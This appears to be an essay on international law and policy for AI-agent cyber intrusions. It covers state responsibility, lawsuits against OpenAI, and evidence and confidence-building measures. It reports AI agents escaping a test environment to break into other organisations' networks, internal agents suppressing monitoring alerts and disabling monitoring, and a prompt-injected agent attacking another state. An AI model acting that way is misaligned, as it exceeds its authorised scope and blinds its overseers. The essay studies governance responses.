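Governments disagree about whether due diligence is a binding rule in cyberspace. France, Germany and the Netherlands have said that it is. Britain said in 2021 that state practice had not yet established such a rule, and the equivalent UN norm is voluntary. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 records a majority view among its experts that the duty begins only when a state knows or should know of a harmful operation, and does not require the state to monitor networks or prevent such operations in advance. On that view, a government may owe the victim nothing if its own laboratories did not tell it about the operation. Other scholars want a duty of prevention like the one in environmental law, which would require a government to check how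 its laboratories contain their agents. The 2026 intrusions would make it harder for a government to argue that it had no reason to check.

What counts as reasonable depends partly on what a government can do. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes a US export-control directive that required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, which in effect disabled them for every customer. A government that can do this will have difficulty convincing a victim that it has no power over its AI laboratories.

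### An agent that a third state has subverted

If country C's intelligence service plants instructions in country A's military AI agent and the agent attacks country B, C is responsible because its service used the agent as a tool. A's position is less clear, because the articles cover an organ that one state lends to another but not one that another state hijacks.

If an adversary subverts state A's AI agent and uses it to harm state B, whether the act counts as A's may depend on the method. A prompt injection that pushes the agent slightly beyond its mission is more like bribing a soldier to fire across the border while on duty, which would probably make the act A's as well as the adversary's. Replacing the whole model is more like stealing a missile, which would not make the act A's. In either case, A should stop the agent once it knows, and B could argue that A was careless in leaving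 the agent so easy to subvert.

B also takes a legal risk if it responds. The law allows countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make a state comply with its obligations, but only against the state that is actually responsible. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that misjudges who is responsible acts at its own risk. If B sincerely blames A for something only C did and disables A's power grid in return, B has committed a wrong of its own.

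### Liability in domestic courts

A victim can also pursue the company, which is usually easier than suing a foreign navy because governments, unlike private laboratories, have broad immunity in other countries' courts. Albanese promised "legal consequences" for the Australian intrusion, but Hall noted at the time, in *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*, that it was unclear what they would be, since no court had yet heard a case about this kind of autonomous hacking.

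Criminal liability seems unlikely in the United States. ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reports that some legal experts told the Associated Press that prosecutors would face an extremely high burden, because nothing suggests that the companies designed their models to break into other networks. FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create models for a criminal purpose. That would cover someone who directed an agent to attack, but not a laboratory that lost control of one.

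In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo said that a company would have to be at least reckless to be held responsible for a crime, by which he meant that it was substantially certain the crime would occur and went ahead anyway. Recklessness usually requires only that someone knowingly took an unjustifiable risk. Under that usual test, the warnings the company had received would matter a great deal. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared such a company to a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked.

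Another law professor, Gabriel Weil, pointed out that OpenAI would be liable if an employee had broken into Hugging Face in the course of the job, but that the law treats an agent's conduct very differently. The case is difficult because, as the San Francisco broadcaster KQED summarized, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company. Some lawyers would make the developer pay whenever its agent escapes and does damage. Others would ask whether the developer had been negligent, which depends on whether it could have foreseen the escape. Calo expects the lack of precedent to help the first defendant, but not later ones.

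Hugging Face decided not to sue for now, so American states took the lead. In early August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote to OpenAI on behalf of 15 states. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that the states told the company to keep everything related to the intrusion, including its use of any other accounts or services. This protected evidence that foreign investigators might also need. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena later that month.

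California sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. Neither claim requires that anyone ordered the attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

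California wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company has published detailed technical and independent reports. The court has yet to test the allegations, and the complaint simplifies some of the facts. For instance, California alleges that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, although each company held part of the evidence.

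Liability gives laboratories a reason to contain their agents, but also to say less after an incident. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Such caution could be dangerous if a foreign government were waiting for the same records to decide whether it had been deliberately attacked.

### Making "we did not order this" believable

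In February 2023 a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. China's foreign ministry expressed regret and said it was a civilian weather research airship that had strayed because of "force majeure". American officials were sure it was a surveillance balloon, and a fighter shot it down. Yet some US analysts later thought winds had blown it off course, possibly from a route towards Guam. If so, China's lie about the balloon's purpose made its true account of the route hard to believe. A government that lost control of an AI agent it had sent to spy on a rival would be tempted to lie in the same way, admitting that the agent had strayed but hiding its purpose.

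Countries have verified sensitive claims before. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from the outside, although the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only one of them. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent, because nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that any trained expert can check. Methods for examining a model's internal activity do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

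An accused state would therefore have to offer several weaker kinds of evidence:

| What the state offers | What it could show | What it would reveal | Could a guilty state imitate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of the agent's instructions and actions | Whether the recorded instructions called for the attack | Other operations, targets and intelligence sources | Yes, if it kept the only logs or gave the real order by word of mouth |
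| Access to the model for reruns | Whether the agent does the same thing without an order | Abilities and weaknesses that a rival could exploit | Partly; it could supply a copy trained to misbehave |
| A joint investigation | Whether the logs, the machines and the staff's accounts agree | Secret methods, possibly on both sides | With difficulty, if the victim's investigators choose what to examine |
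| Compensation | That the state will accept a cost | Very little | Yes, if the attack was worth more than the payment |
| Shutting the agent down | That the state can stop the agent and is willing to | How much control it has | Yes, once the attack has done its work |

Shutting the agent down is urgent, but if the state does it within minutes, the victim may doubt that the state ever lost control. Deleting the agent would also destroy evidence that could clear the state.

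Compensation can calm a dispute even if the other government doesn't believe the explanation. The United States paid China $28 million for the damage to its embassy in Belgrade, but China continued to reject the American explanation. After an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal responsibility. Payments like these help the victims, but a government that had acted deliberately could easily afford them too.

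An offer is good evidence of innocence only if an innocent state is much more likely to make it than a guilty one. Suppose the victim starts out thinking that there is an even chance the attack was ordered, and estimates how each kind of state would behave. The numbers are invented:

| What the accused state does | Chance if innocent | Chance if guilty | Victim's new estimate that it is innocent |
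|---|---|---|---|
| Offers compensation | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Lets the victim's investigators choose what to inspect | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| Refuses that inspection | 60% | 95% | 39% |

The inspection is far more convincing than the money. But refusing an inspection should lower the victim's estimate that the state is innocent only from 50 to 39 percent, because many innocent states would also refuse in order to protect military secrets. Officials who treat a refusal as proof of guilt would often be wrong.

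The accused state still has a legal reason to open its records. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice recognised that a victim state often can't obtain direct proof from territory another state controls, and allowed it to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. Albania's silence made it easier for the judges to draw inferences, though its control of the evidence did not shift the burden of proof.

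A state could also make its logs more believable before anything goes wrong. Each hour it could compute a hash of the latest logs and deposit it with a neutral body, which would learn nothing about the logs' contents. After an incident, the state would give the victim the relevant logs to check against the deposited hashes. A match would prove that nobody had altered those logs since the deposit, but not that they were complete or truthful when the hash was made. Boone reports that, according to California, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, so even an honest owner's logs may have gaps.

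Reporting an intrusion that the victim has not noticed is perhaps the best evidence of innocence, because a spy service would normally have no reason to do it. OpenAI apparently did this for Australia, but only 30 days after discovering the intrusion. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that the company had wanted to investigate and give a full account, and later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A suspicious rival would have wondered what the company did during those 30 days. It is therefore more convincing to warn the victim early with incomplete findings than to give a full account late.

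OpenAI's later efforts were mostly about repairing the relationship. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it apologised and offered to help develop ways for developers and governments to identify, disclose and respond to such incidents. It also promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. These steps would not prove to a sceptic that the intrusion happened without orders. Australia did not need much proof, because the United States is an ally and, as the political scientist Michael Horowitz told Hall, "Australia wants OpenAI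 to be there".

A government accused by a rival could also punish the laboratory. A large fine or a prosecution in open court is hard to stage, though a determined government could sacrifice a company to protect its intelligence service. California's suit is some evidence that officials there disapprove of what OpenAI did, but it would not reassure a foreign government that suspected a federal agency.

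### What governments could arrange beforehand

Most of these offers would work better if both sides had agreed on them before a crisis. Strategists call such agreements confidence-building measures. CNAS defines them as steps that states take, alone or together, to build trust and prevent inadvertent conflict, usually through transparency, notification and monitoring. Unlike arms control, they don't necessarily limit what states may own.

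In their CNAS paper, Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed, among other things, an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, visible markings for them, areas where states would not send them, and strict human control of nuclear launches. The nuclear proposal has made the most progress. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States also led a non-binding political declaration on responsible military use of AI in 2023, which dozens of countries have endorsed, though China has not. The incidents agreement has apparently remained a proposal. It would suit ships and drones better than an agent on an office network, which can't be visibly marked.

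Several other arrangements already exist, but they would leave large gaps after an intrusion by an AI agent:

| Arrangement | Status | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| US–Russian communication links for cyber incidents | Agreed in 2013 | They connect governments, but a company may be the first to know |
| UN directory of national contacts for cyber incidents | Operating since 2024 | It carries messages but doesn't help anyone verify them |
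| Incident reporting by AI developers under EU and Californian law | In force | Reports go to regulators, not to foreign victims |
| OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment | Published in 2026; voluntary | The company decides what to report |
| Agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems | Proposed | It needs rivals to agree on what counts as an incident |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed in November 2026 | Governments have not yet negotiated its terms |
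| Deposited log hashes and joint forensic teams for AI incidents | Ideas only | States would have to expose secret systems |

A back channel is useful only if the other side answers. The Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart on the day the United States shot down the balloon. A back channel can also help a government that is about to make an accusation. Alpert describes a 2026 case in which US forces prepared to intercept a ship because they believed China was using it to move nuclear weapon parts. Officials discovered in time that a chatbot had invented the intelligence. Asking Beijing might have exposed the error sooner, but it would have told China what the Americans were watching, and the Americans might not have believed the answer.

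Notification rules would have to apply to the companies. Somani and colleagues' RAND report on emergency preparedness found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach among developers. It recommended that governments and developers agree on a shared definition and criteria for detection, and that developers rehearse their escalation procedures. It also recommended that governments consider mandatory reporting and set up disclosure channels that protect employees who use them. Stone cites a report that OpenAI employees raised concerns about test monitoring months before the Hugging Face intrusion and that the company ignored them. Employees might have been able to use a protected channel to warn someone in government who would act.

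Disclosure thresholds matter because a company and a foreign government may judge the same event differently. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI identified incidents at four Australian bodies but decided that the one at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare did not meet its criterion for disclosure, because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". That may have been right, but a government that later found the traces might wonder why nobody had told it. California's law covers a loss of control mainly when it causes death or injury, so it would miss most intrusions that matter for espionage. Stone argues that the law should require companies to tell affected organisations about incidents, because the companies hold almost all the evidence those organisations need.

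Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" on AI could eventually address some of this. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek the compact, which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a promising forum because the United States, China, Russia and India all belong to it. A promise to disclose incidents would help with disavowal only if it settled who must be told, how quickly, and what evidence must come with the warning.

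Joint forensic teams would need the most preparation. Civil aviation offers a working model. After a crash abroad, the country where it happened normally leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may send representatives. A similar rule for AI agents would bring together the victim's country, the operator's and the developer's. But aircraft wreckage usually lies in the country leading the investigation, whereas most of the evidence about an agent is on its owner's computers. The team would have to work there, as METR's researchers did at OpenAI, with clearances and copying limits that the governments had agreed in advance. The aviation rules also exclude military aircraft, and governments would probably want the same exception for military agents.
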